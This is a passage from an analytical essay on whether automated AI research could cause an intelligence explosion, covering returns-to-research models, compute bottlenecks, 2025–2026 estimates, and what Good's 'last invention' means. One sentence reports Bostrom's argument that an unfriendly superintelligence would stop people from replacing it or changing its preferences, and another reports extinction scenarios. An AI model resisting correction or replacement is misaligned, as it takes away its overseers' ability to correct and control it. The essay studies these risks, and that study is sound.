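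He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil why a chart of Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, continued at the same rate after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a brain. Kurzweil answered that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. But human researchers produced that trend by working on problems of a certain difficulty, and there is no obvious reason why far better researchers would produce exactly the same one. A useful model therefore has to separate the researchers' effort from the difficulty of the problems they work on.

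### Effort against difficulty

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) introduces such a model with a simple example. An AI researcher writes one paper a month. After 2 papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, two researchers need 3 months for the next 6 papers, and four need 4.5 months for the 18 after that, so progress slows down.

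Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Two researchers write the next 3 papers in 1.5 months, the doubling after that takes just over a month, and the calculated number of researchers becomes infinite after 8 months. Research gets harder in both cases, but the number of researchers doubles each time, so progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed per doubling rises by less than a factor of two each time.

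Economists who study research use a more general version. *A* is software efficiency, or how much useful work AI can do with a given amount of compute. Chess gives a good illustration. Yudkowsky notes that Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 and ran on 11.8 billion calculations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion. The later program played much better with a fifth of the computing power. *S* is research effort, and the model is

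growth rate of *A* = *k* *S*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*).

- *k* is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- *λ* measures how well extra effort adds up. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work, which economists call "stepping on toes".
- *β* measures how quickly research gets harder. If *β* is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

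When people do the research, *S* grows only as fast as companies hire. For *A* to grow at a steady rate, the right-hand side must stay constant, so *λ* times the growth rate of *S* must equal *β* times the growth rate of *A*. Software efficiency then grows *λ*/*β* times as fast as research effort. This ratio is *r*, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If effort doubles every two years and software efficiency doubles every year, *r* is 2.

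When AI does all the research on fixed hardware, *S* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers. Writing *S* as *cA*, where *c* is now just a constant, gives

growth rate of *A* = *k* *c*^*λ* *A*^(*λ*−*β*).

The growth rate rises as the software improves if *λ* is greater than *β*, which means that *r* is above 1. It stays the same if they are equal and falls if *λ* is smaller. Step 4 of Good's argument, read as a claim about software alone, therefore means that *r* is greater than 1.

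This also avoids having to choose a scale for intelligence. Eth and Davidson count an improvement in ability as one doubling if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would. They support the equation partly with economic history, since growth stayed roughly constant in the 20th century while the number of researchers grew exponentially, as a model of this kind predicts. They admit the evidence for AI in particular is mostly indirect and that another relationship might fit better.

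### Three values of *r*

Each time *A* doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(*λ*−*β*), so the next doubling takes 2^(*β*−*λ*) times as long. With *λ* set to 1, *β* is 1/*r*, and the factor is

2^(1/*r* − 1).

This is 0.71 when *r* is 2, exactly 1 when *r* is 1, and 1.35 when *r* is 0.7. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 6 months.

| *r* | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings, about 1,000 times |
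|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | 27 years |

With *r* at 2, the infinite series of times adds up to 6/(1 − 0.707), or about 20 months, so the model diverges at that point.

With *r* at 0.7, progress fades but never reaches a limit, unlike the gains of 1, 1/2 and 1/4. It can still be fast at first. Eth and Davidson give an example with the same *r* in which software first doubles in one month, which they think is plausible if AI adds a huge number of researchers at once. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in less than a year. Chan and colleagues' definition depends only on pace, so a year like that could count as an explosion even though progress slows throughout.

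The value of *λ* changes the timing. If *r* is still 2 but *λ* is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the last, and the model diverges after about 38 months instead of 20. Eth and Davidson expect AI researchers to duplicate less work than people, because copies of a system can share what they know more easily. Solomonoff went further in an afterthought to his paper, arguing that a machine *n* times as large would be much more than *n* times as productive because its parts could exchange information in every detail. In this model, that would mean a *λ* above 1. His argument is less convincing for today's agents, which mostly run as separate copies and communicate by writing to each other.

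Eth and Davidson conclude that *r* is probably above 1, but in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) considers the growth assumptions behind a rapid explosion scientifically implausible.

### Why the model's infinity is not a forecast

With *r* at 2, the eleventh doubling takes less than six days, the twenty-first about four hours, and the thirty-first eight minutes. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, and nobody could design, train and test a better one in eight minutes. The equation sets no minimum time for an experiment, so it becomes unrealistic long before it diverges.

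Software improvement also has physical limits. Signals take time to travel through a computer, and a fixed amount of hardware can run only a finite, though enormous, number of different programs. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall as software approaches such limits, but it might fall much earlier for other reasons. When *r* is above 1, the model predicts that progress will speed up until something outside the equation slows it down.

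How far software can improve is therefore a separate question from how quickly it improves. If the existing hardware allowed at most a thousandfold improvement, all three cases in the table would reach the same level of capability, after 20 months, 5 years or 27 years. People would have far less time to react in the first case.

### Software, chips and factories

So far the model has kept the hardware fixed, but AI could improve that too. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organization Forethought distinguish three feedback loops:

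- *Software*: AI develops better algorithms, training methods and data, which produce better AI on the same chips.
- *Chip technology*: AI designs better chips, each of which can do more AI work.
- *Chip production*: AI and robots build more chip factories, which supply more chips to run AI.

The software loop has the shortest delay, mainly the time it takes to train a new model, while the two hardware loops can take years. These delays slow growth without stopping it, as the delayed neutrons did in the Chicago reactor.

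A second loop, through better chips, can make progress accelerate where software improvement alone would fade. Suppose each doubling of research effort produces 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of chip performance. These figures are invented, and they assume that each kind of research gets a fixed share of the effort. Neither loop would accelerate alone, but together they produce 1.2 doublings of AI labour for each doubling of effort. The combined *r* is therefore 1.2, which is above 1, so progress speeds up, although delays in making chips could keep it slow for years.

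Chip production works differently because it does not depend on new ideas. A company can double its output by building a second factory like the first. If AI and robots could do all the work, including making more robots, production could grow exponentially without further inventions, until it ran short of energy, materials or land. Better technology would shorten the doubling time. Solomonoff's model combines these two hardware loops in a simple form, in which research makes computing cheaper and a steady budget keeps buying more of it.

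The software loop is also the hardest for outsiders to notice. A company could run it inside its existing data centres, whereas the other two loops involve suppliers, power stations and building sites, often in several countries. Eth and Davidson point out that most proposals to regulate AI rely on tracking hardware. If software improved very quickly, a developer could build a far more dangerous system without buying new chips, so regulators would also have to monitor the company's research and test the models it uses internally.

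## Diminishing returns, limited compute and current estimates

The software loop speeds up only if *r*, the returns to research, is above 1. Some sceptics expect *r* to be below 1. Others think scarce compute, or a machine's dependence on its surroundings, would stop the acceleration early whatever *r* is.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

Much of the evidence for diminishing returns comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb. They studied computer chips, crops, medicines and individual firms, and found in most cases that research effort was rising while each researcher produced less progress. By 2014, doubling chip density took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

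Thorstad uses this evidence to argue that an explosion is implausible. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so he expects a machine's improvements to itself to become progressively harder. He also argues that large increases in computing power have usually brought much smaller increases in performance, as in chess and Go. An explosion would break with this pattern, so he thinks people should require unusually strong evidence before believing in one.

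The usual reply is that research effort would grow too, because better AI systems would supply more and better researchers. The chip figures show how much this matters. Density doubled about every two years, which makes roughly 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, while an 18-fold increase in effort is only 4.2 doublings. For chips, then,

*r* ≈ 21 / 4.2 = 5.

Although ideas got much harder to find, each doubling of research effort still produced about five doublings of chip density. If the chips had done the research, so that twice the density meant twice the researchers, progress would have accelerated. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same general point, that progress can speed up even when each advance takes more work than the last, provided that more people work in parallel or share their results well enough to avoid duplicating work.

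An *r* of 5 is probably too high for software on fixed hardware. Chan and colleagues note that Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by spending, which covers equipment as well as people, and that the returns to labour alone would be lower. Returns also vary widely between fields. For the American economy as a whole, the Bloom study implies an *r* of only about a third. The fact that ideas get harder to find therefore doesn't refute the argument for an explosion, but it does mean that someone has to measure *r* for AI software.

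Thorstad's point about performance in games is difficult to assess because, like Chalmers's proportionality thesis, it depends on the scale.

### Estimates of *r* for AI

The standard method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and staff at the leading companies by a factor of about 2.4. He divides the natural logarithms of these factors:

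*r* = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

Both numbers are hard to estimate. Eth and Davidson found that the compute required to train a language model to a given level had halved about every 8 months, while the cost of running one had halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper. They chose 6 months as their estimate for both. In other areas of AI, halving times ranged from 25 days for the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition.

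Three other sets of estimates are commonly used. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied computer chess in *Estimating idea production* (2024). Davidson and Houlden used computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ho and Whitfill covered several fields, including language models, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by Epoch AI.

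| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

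Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. The highest central estimate is for language models, the systems most likely to automate AI research. But Ho and Whitfill warn that the data behind the whole debate are less reliable than most people realize. For instance, they measured research effort by counting the people who published papers in each field. If a field is defined too narrowly, this count leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed to its progress.

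A more serious problem is that compute grew enormously during the same years. Some software improvements help only very large models, so researchers might never have found or used them on fixed hardware. Gundlach and colleagues retrained old designs with and without particular innovations to measure each one's contribution. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, this implies an *r* of about 0.1.

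This is the best evidence for a low *r*, though it may exaggerate the problem. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that researchers found improvements suited to large models because their companies kept building larger ones. With fixed hardware, they would have had a reason to look for different improvements. The estimates also mostly leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind were often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute for some tasks, and occasionally about a hundredfold increase.

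### How far researchers can replace compute

Because tests use compute, a company with a million automated researchers and only its present chips might have a great many untested ideas.

Economists describe this kind of limit with the *elasticity of substitution*. This is the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If it is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, so researchers who cannot get more compute can still make progress by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits the value of the other.

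With equal weights on compute *K* and research labour *L*, and an elasticity *σ*, the standard formula for research output is

(½*K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + ½*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

Both inputs start at 1, so output does too. Now suppose compute stays at 1 and labour grows.

| Research labour | Output at *σ* = 0.5 | Output at *σ* = 0.8 | Output at *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
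| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 8.3 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No limit |

When *σ* is below 1, the term for labour approaches zero as labour grows, which leaves a maximum of 2^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)). In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson describes a version of the objection with an elasticity *σ* of about 0.83. In that version, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast.

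If progress could speed up at most 30-fold, it could not accelerate forever, but a year's progress could still happen in 12 days, which would meet Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion by pace. With an elasticity of 0.5, progress could only double in speed. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) therefore treats a lasting multiple of the old speed as separate from both an explosion and a fizzle.

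In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, the data give an elasticity of 2.58, which would make researchers and compute good substitutes.

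The authors then allowed for the growth of models. An experiment that resembles a leading model takes far more compute than it did ten years ago, so they counted experiments of that size instead of raw compute. This gave an estimated elasticity of −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

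The two answers are very far apart, and the data are too limited to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

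Davidson replies, in his paper with Eth, that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments on the same chips, both inputs double. Output then doubles whatever the elasticity, and compute is not a bottleneck.

This works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed difficulty. Whitfill and Wu point out that more efficient software improves the final training run by the same proportion as the experiments. If every useful test has to be a tenth the size of that run, the company can still run only the same number of tests. A researcher who could learn as much from tests a hundredth the size of the final run could do ten times as many, but that is a one-time gain. To escape the bottleneck, researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting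 how large models will perform from tests on small ones. They have had some success with this, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve it, though they also call the evidence on compute mixed.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who later designed the ARC-AGI tests, rejected the idea of an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to a body, an environment and a culture. For example, a newly made human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive long at the bottom of the sea. He also argued that most of what people can do depends on tools and knowledge that others built up over centuries, so a machine that improved only its "brain" would soon be limited by its situation.

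Chollet added that science already improves itself, since discoveries give scientists better instruments and methods. But he thought science had advanced at a roughly steady pace even as the number of scientists grew exponentially.

Yudkowsky replied within weeks. He agreed that surroundings matter but denied that they explain the difference between species, since a chimpanzee that grows up among people does not learn physics. He argued that human brains, which evolved among hunter-gatherers, can handle problems no hunter-gatherer met because the world has regularities that a general learner can exploit. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which had recently taught itself Go from the rules alone and within days surpassed what human players had learned over centuries.

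AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the claim that a machine needs human culture, but Go has exact rules and a clear winner. AI research is fairly similar, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. In biology, an agent may have to wait months for a laboratory result. Chollet's objection is therefore much weaker against machines that improve at AI research than against machines that improve at everything.

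Cunningham and colleagues model this difference by separating *narrow* capabilities, which help with AI research, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow capabilities have to feed back into research, so progress in algorithms could accelerate while AI systems remained mediocre at work that needs slow or expensive data from the world. Step 4 of Good's argument is that machines would leave human intelligence far behind in general. A narrow acceleration would not achieve that unless the narrow systems discovered how to build broader ones.

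Even narrow progress may come in spurts. AI might be very good at improving one part of the training process but bad at improving another, which would soon take up most of the compute. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip.

### The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues

In a paper published on 15 September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and reply that it might not, because of diminishing returns or bottlenecks. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, and mostly study a weaker outcome, *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI systems keep AI progress accelerating without any growth in human labour or compute.

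In their model, that happens when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- *The return to research* is essentially *r*. Efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, on the estimates they use, so they set it at 1.
- *The response of capability to efficiency* comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or 4.5 points for each doubling. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.
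- *The response of research effort to capability* is the proportion by which one more point on the index increases effective research effort. They had almost no direct evidence on it, so they calculated what it would have to be.

The feedback loop can sustain itself if each additional point on the index raises research effort by about 15%. Doubling research effort doubles efficiency, which adds 4.5 points to the index, and at 15% per point, those 4.5 points roughly double research effort again. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to sustain the loop.

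To estimate the actual figure, they compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025, which scores 16 points less and gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about 4 times as productive. Spread over 16 points, this is

4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point.

At 9%, doubling research effort leads to only about 1.5 times as much effort in the next round, so progress fades. Cunningham and colleagues think the 4-fold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and they believe the effect of each point has been growing.

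The comparison between 9% and 15% is less decisive than it looks, because the threshold depends on the return to research. Their survey of the evidence includes estimates of efficiency growth from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold changes as follows.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
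| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With 10-fold growth, 9% per point would already be enough. The conclusion reverses at growth of about 7-fold a year. Effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

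### The estimate by Chan and colleagues

Two weeks later, on 28 September, Chan and colleagues published their paper. Its 22 authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. They warn policymakers, but they call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. Olson (2026) reported in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they consider an explosion far from certain.

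The estimate assumes that AI research is fully automated. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and in one set of tests a model used about 500,000 tokens on a task that lasted up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The calculation also assumes that an expert-level system would cost about as much to run as today's models.

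They then ask how quickly progress would accelerate, using the growth model in which *λ* measures how much extra researchers speed up progress and *β* measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.4. The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, as it does now, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today.

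This calculation has two weaknesses. The first is that it uses a *λ* above 1, although large groups normally duplicate some of their work. Tadepalli excludes such values, as do Whitfill and Wu. If *λ* is 1 and *r* is unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months instead of 17, a modest difference.

The other, more serious weakness is that the calculation leaves out limits on compute and data, long training runs, and tasks that are hard to automate, which Chan and colleagues discuss separately. By the ninth doubling, efficiency is doubling every 15 days, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Developers could repeatedly improve an existing model instead of training a new one, or find ways to train faster, but Chan and colleagues say nobody knows how far this can go. They also expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress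 after 2028. Practice on problems with checkable answers can partly replace that text.

The two September papers agree partly because they use the same evidence. Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham and colleagues when they write that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. Chan's co-authors also include Eth and Davidson, who produced some of the best-known estimates of *r*.

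### Two conditions instead of one

The most detailed response so far came on 27 October from Tadepalli, who works at the same institute as Chan. He objects to the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Chan and colleagues had raised a similar doubt about their own calculation.

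He replaces the single measure of software quality with two. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. Each has its own version of *r*, and both have to be above 1. Progress is limited by the tasks that still need people if only efficiency improves, while improving only capability spreads the same computing power over more tasks without increasing the supply of automated labour.

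Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. In his model, work consists of tasks of different lengths, and each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The return for efficiency, 1.07 in the table above, barely exceeds it.

He then drew 200,000 random combinations of values from the plausible range of each input. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as a 49% chance of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose and the data come from the past. His model also leaves out the compute that experiments need and assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so it does not describe the full automation that Chan and colleagues start from. It does show that even a high estimate of capability is not enough on its own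 to predict an explosion.

### The measurement that would help most

In these simulations, the growth of software efficiency matters more than any other input. Tadepalli calculates that learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. No cases in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. Depending on which of his four sources for this number he used, *r* would be 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 or 0.10. The threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' paper is just as sensitive to efficiency growth.

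AI companies could supply much of the missing information by publishing how much compute their recent models needed, in training and in use, to reach a fixed score. But historical data cannot separate the effect of research from the effect of growing compute. Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments are the best source of new evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A company could reduce the cost by using AI agents for the extra labour, or by asking managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

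Asking managers how much output would rise if labour doubled would reveal little about the compute bottleneck. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling labour multiplies output by 1.33 if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, and by 1.46 if it is 2, a difference no manager could detect. With a thousand times the labour, output is 2 times as high in the first case and 266 times as high in the second. Only AI agents could provide that much labour at a reasonable price, so a useful experiment would give teams the same compute and vary the number of agents by factors of ten. It would then measure how much the teams reduce the compute a model needs to reach a fixed score. Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether the improvements depend on scale.

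Cunningham and colleagues describe a small, related test run by METR. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, a task on which human volunteers also compete. For people, each 1% of extra speed costs about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence. The spending covered the agents' experiments as well as the agents themselves, so a shortage of compute is probably not the whole explanation. These agents may have run out of good ideas before people would have.

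## What "the last invention" means and what it depends on

Even if machines improve at an accelerating rate, step 5 makes a further claim, and it is about people. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people "need ever make". Writers who borrow the phrase often have a different idea in mind:

- *No need*: people can stop inventing, because the machine will do it for them.
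- *No use*: people can go on inventing, but nothing they invent is worth having.
- *No permission*: the machine, or whoever controls it, stops people from inventing.
- *No survivors*: nobody is left to invent anything.

Suppose a retired engineer designs a mousetrap in her shed. She might still sell a few if people merely have no need to invent, but if human inventions are no use, nobody will buy hers because the machine's is better and cheaper.

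Good claimed only that people would not need to invent anything more. The 1965 paper also mentions "the opposite possibility", that the human race will become redundant, and the IBM lecture had mentioned extermination. But he treated these as ways the project could go wrong and kept them out of the sentence about the last invention. He came closest to a stronger claim in the introduction, where he writes that later machines "will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines". He was predicting that people would stop designing machines, but they could still invent other things.

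In his 1993 essay, Vinge quotes Good's sentence but predicts that the human era will end soon after people create superhuman intelligence. He considered extinction possible and compared other outcomes to the ways people treat animals. In the extract from *Our Final Invention* (2013), Barrat correctly explains Good's sentence as meaning that people "wouldn't have to invent anything else". The book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, suggests instead that no one will survive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an unfriendly superintelligence would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. People would then be prevented from making the invention that mattered most, a better machine.

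Evidence for one of these ideas may not bear on another. If a machine discovered drugs faster than any laboratory, that would support the claim that people need not invent, but would not show whether the machine would kill them.

### Whether human invention would still be worth doing

Human inventing may still be worthwhile even if a machine invents better than people do. The usual economic argument for this is *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Who should do a task depends on how much other work each party gives up to do it, so someone who is worse at everything can still be worth employing.

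Suppose a machine and a person can each spend the day designing devices or testing them.

| | Designs per day | Tests per day | Tests given up for each design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Person | 1 | 10 | 10 |

If the person spends the day designing, she adds one design. If she runs ten tests instead, the machine no longer has to run them, which frees a tenth of its day for ten more designs. Because of comparative advantage, she is still useful even though the machine is better at both jobs, but she is more useful if she stops inventing and runs tests.

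The answer changes if the machine can run 10,000 tests a day. It then gives up 100 tests for each design it makes, while the person still gives up only ten, so she should design. Human inventing stays worthwhile if the machine's lead in inventing is smaller than its lead in other work, even if the machine is a hundred times better at inventing.

The example also assumes that the machine's time is scarce. If anyone can rent another copy for $50 a day, the person's ten tests are worth at most $5, because a rented machine would do them in a tenth of a day. She can still find work at that price, but she can't live on it. Similarly, horses could still pull carts after farmers bought tractors, but most farmers stopped keeping them once the work no longer paid for the feed.

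The economists Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss the same argument with the example of people and ants. Even ants might have something useful to trade with a far superior being, because whenever that being does one thing, it gives up doing another. They suggest that a paper by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo can be read as a formal version of this reasoning.

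*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that compute can perform all economically valuable work. It divides this work into *bottleneck* work, which is essential for unhindered growth, and *supplementary* work, which is not. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work entirely to people. Wages approach the value of the compute needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income approaches zero.

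Wages can stay constant while labour's share of income shrinks toward zero, as a simplified example shows. Suppose one unit of compute could do all the work people do, and output is proportional to the number of units of compute plus one for people's work. People earn 10% of all income when there are 9 units of compute, 1% when there are 99, and 0.1% when there are 999. Their earnings stay the same because each unit still produces as much as before.

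According to a passage quoted in Fortune (2026), much of today's work "may never be automated" in this model because the compute has more important uses, such as reducing existential risks. But inventing what growth depends on is bottleneck work almost by definition, so machines would do it. The only inventing left entirely to people would be the kind growth doesn't need, such as a new card game. This is close to Good's claim that people need not invent. The model describes the long run, though, and assumes that AGI exists, so it is not evidence that people will build it.

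Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that invention is only the beginning of technical progress. Someone has to turn a new method into products, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to adapt. These stages are usually much slower than invention. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them, which took decades. A program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms.

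An ultraintelligent machine could help with all this. It might plan the new factory or notice that the alarms were distracting the nurses. But it could not make a ten-year drug trial finish in a week, and people could refuse the drug anyway. Putting an invention to use also takes many small inventions, such as a better rota for answering the alarms, and hospital staff may be well placed to make them. Good did not say whether these count as inventions. If they do, "last invention" is an exaggeration at least until machines know the hospital as well as its staff do.

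### Machine discoveries in 2026

The discoveries that companies attributed to their models in 2026 show how much work remains for people after a machine produces a result. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If each family corresponds to one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems.

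OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs that have no Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

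OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. A sign error had invalidated one paper's argument and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company also revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports. These 17 papers make up 2.4% of the total, but the error rate is not yet known because mathematicians have not had time to read most of the papers.

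Some papers are also very hard to read. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a colleague looked at the solution to one of his favourite problems and said he would have put it "straight into the bin" as a journal editor. A correct proof that nobody understands settles a question but gives mathematicians little to build on.

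A larger claim followed on 26 October, when OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists already use it to describe fundamental forces, but nobody had shown that it is mathematically sound. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and its Lean version has about a million lines. A committee of five physicists accepted the proof on 10 November, although they said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written version (quoted in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*).

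The committee's main difficulty was establishing what the model had proved. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid, but people have to decide whether the theorem is the one announced. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. It also found that the proof did not properly credit earlier work.

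Peter Woit of Columbia University still disputes the result's importance. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he argues that it does not solve the existence half of the million-dollar prize problem, although OpenAI's announcement suggested that it did. The official statement of the problem excludes this type of existence proof unless the solver also establishes further properties. Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote that statement, sits on the committee, so well-informed people disagree about what a machine-checked proof amounts to.

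OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, has a related fault. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. But Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

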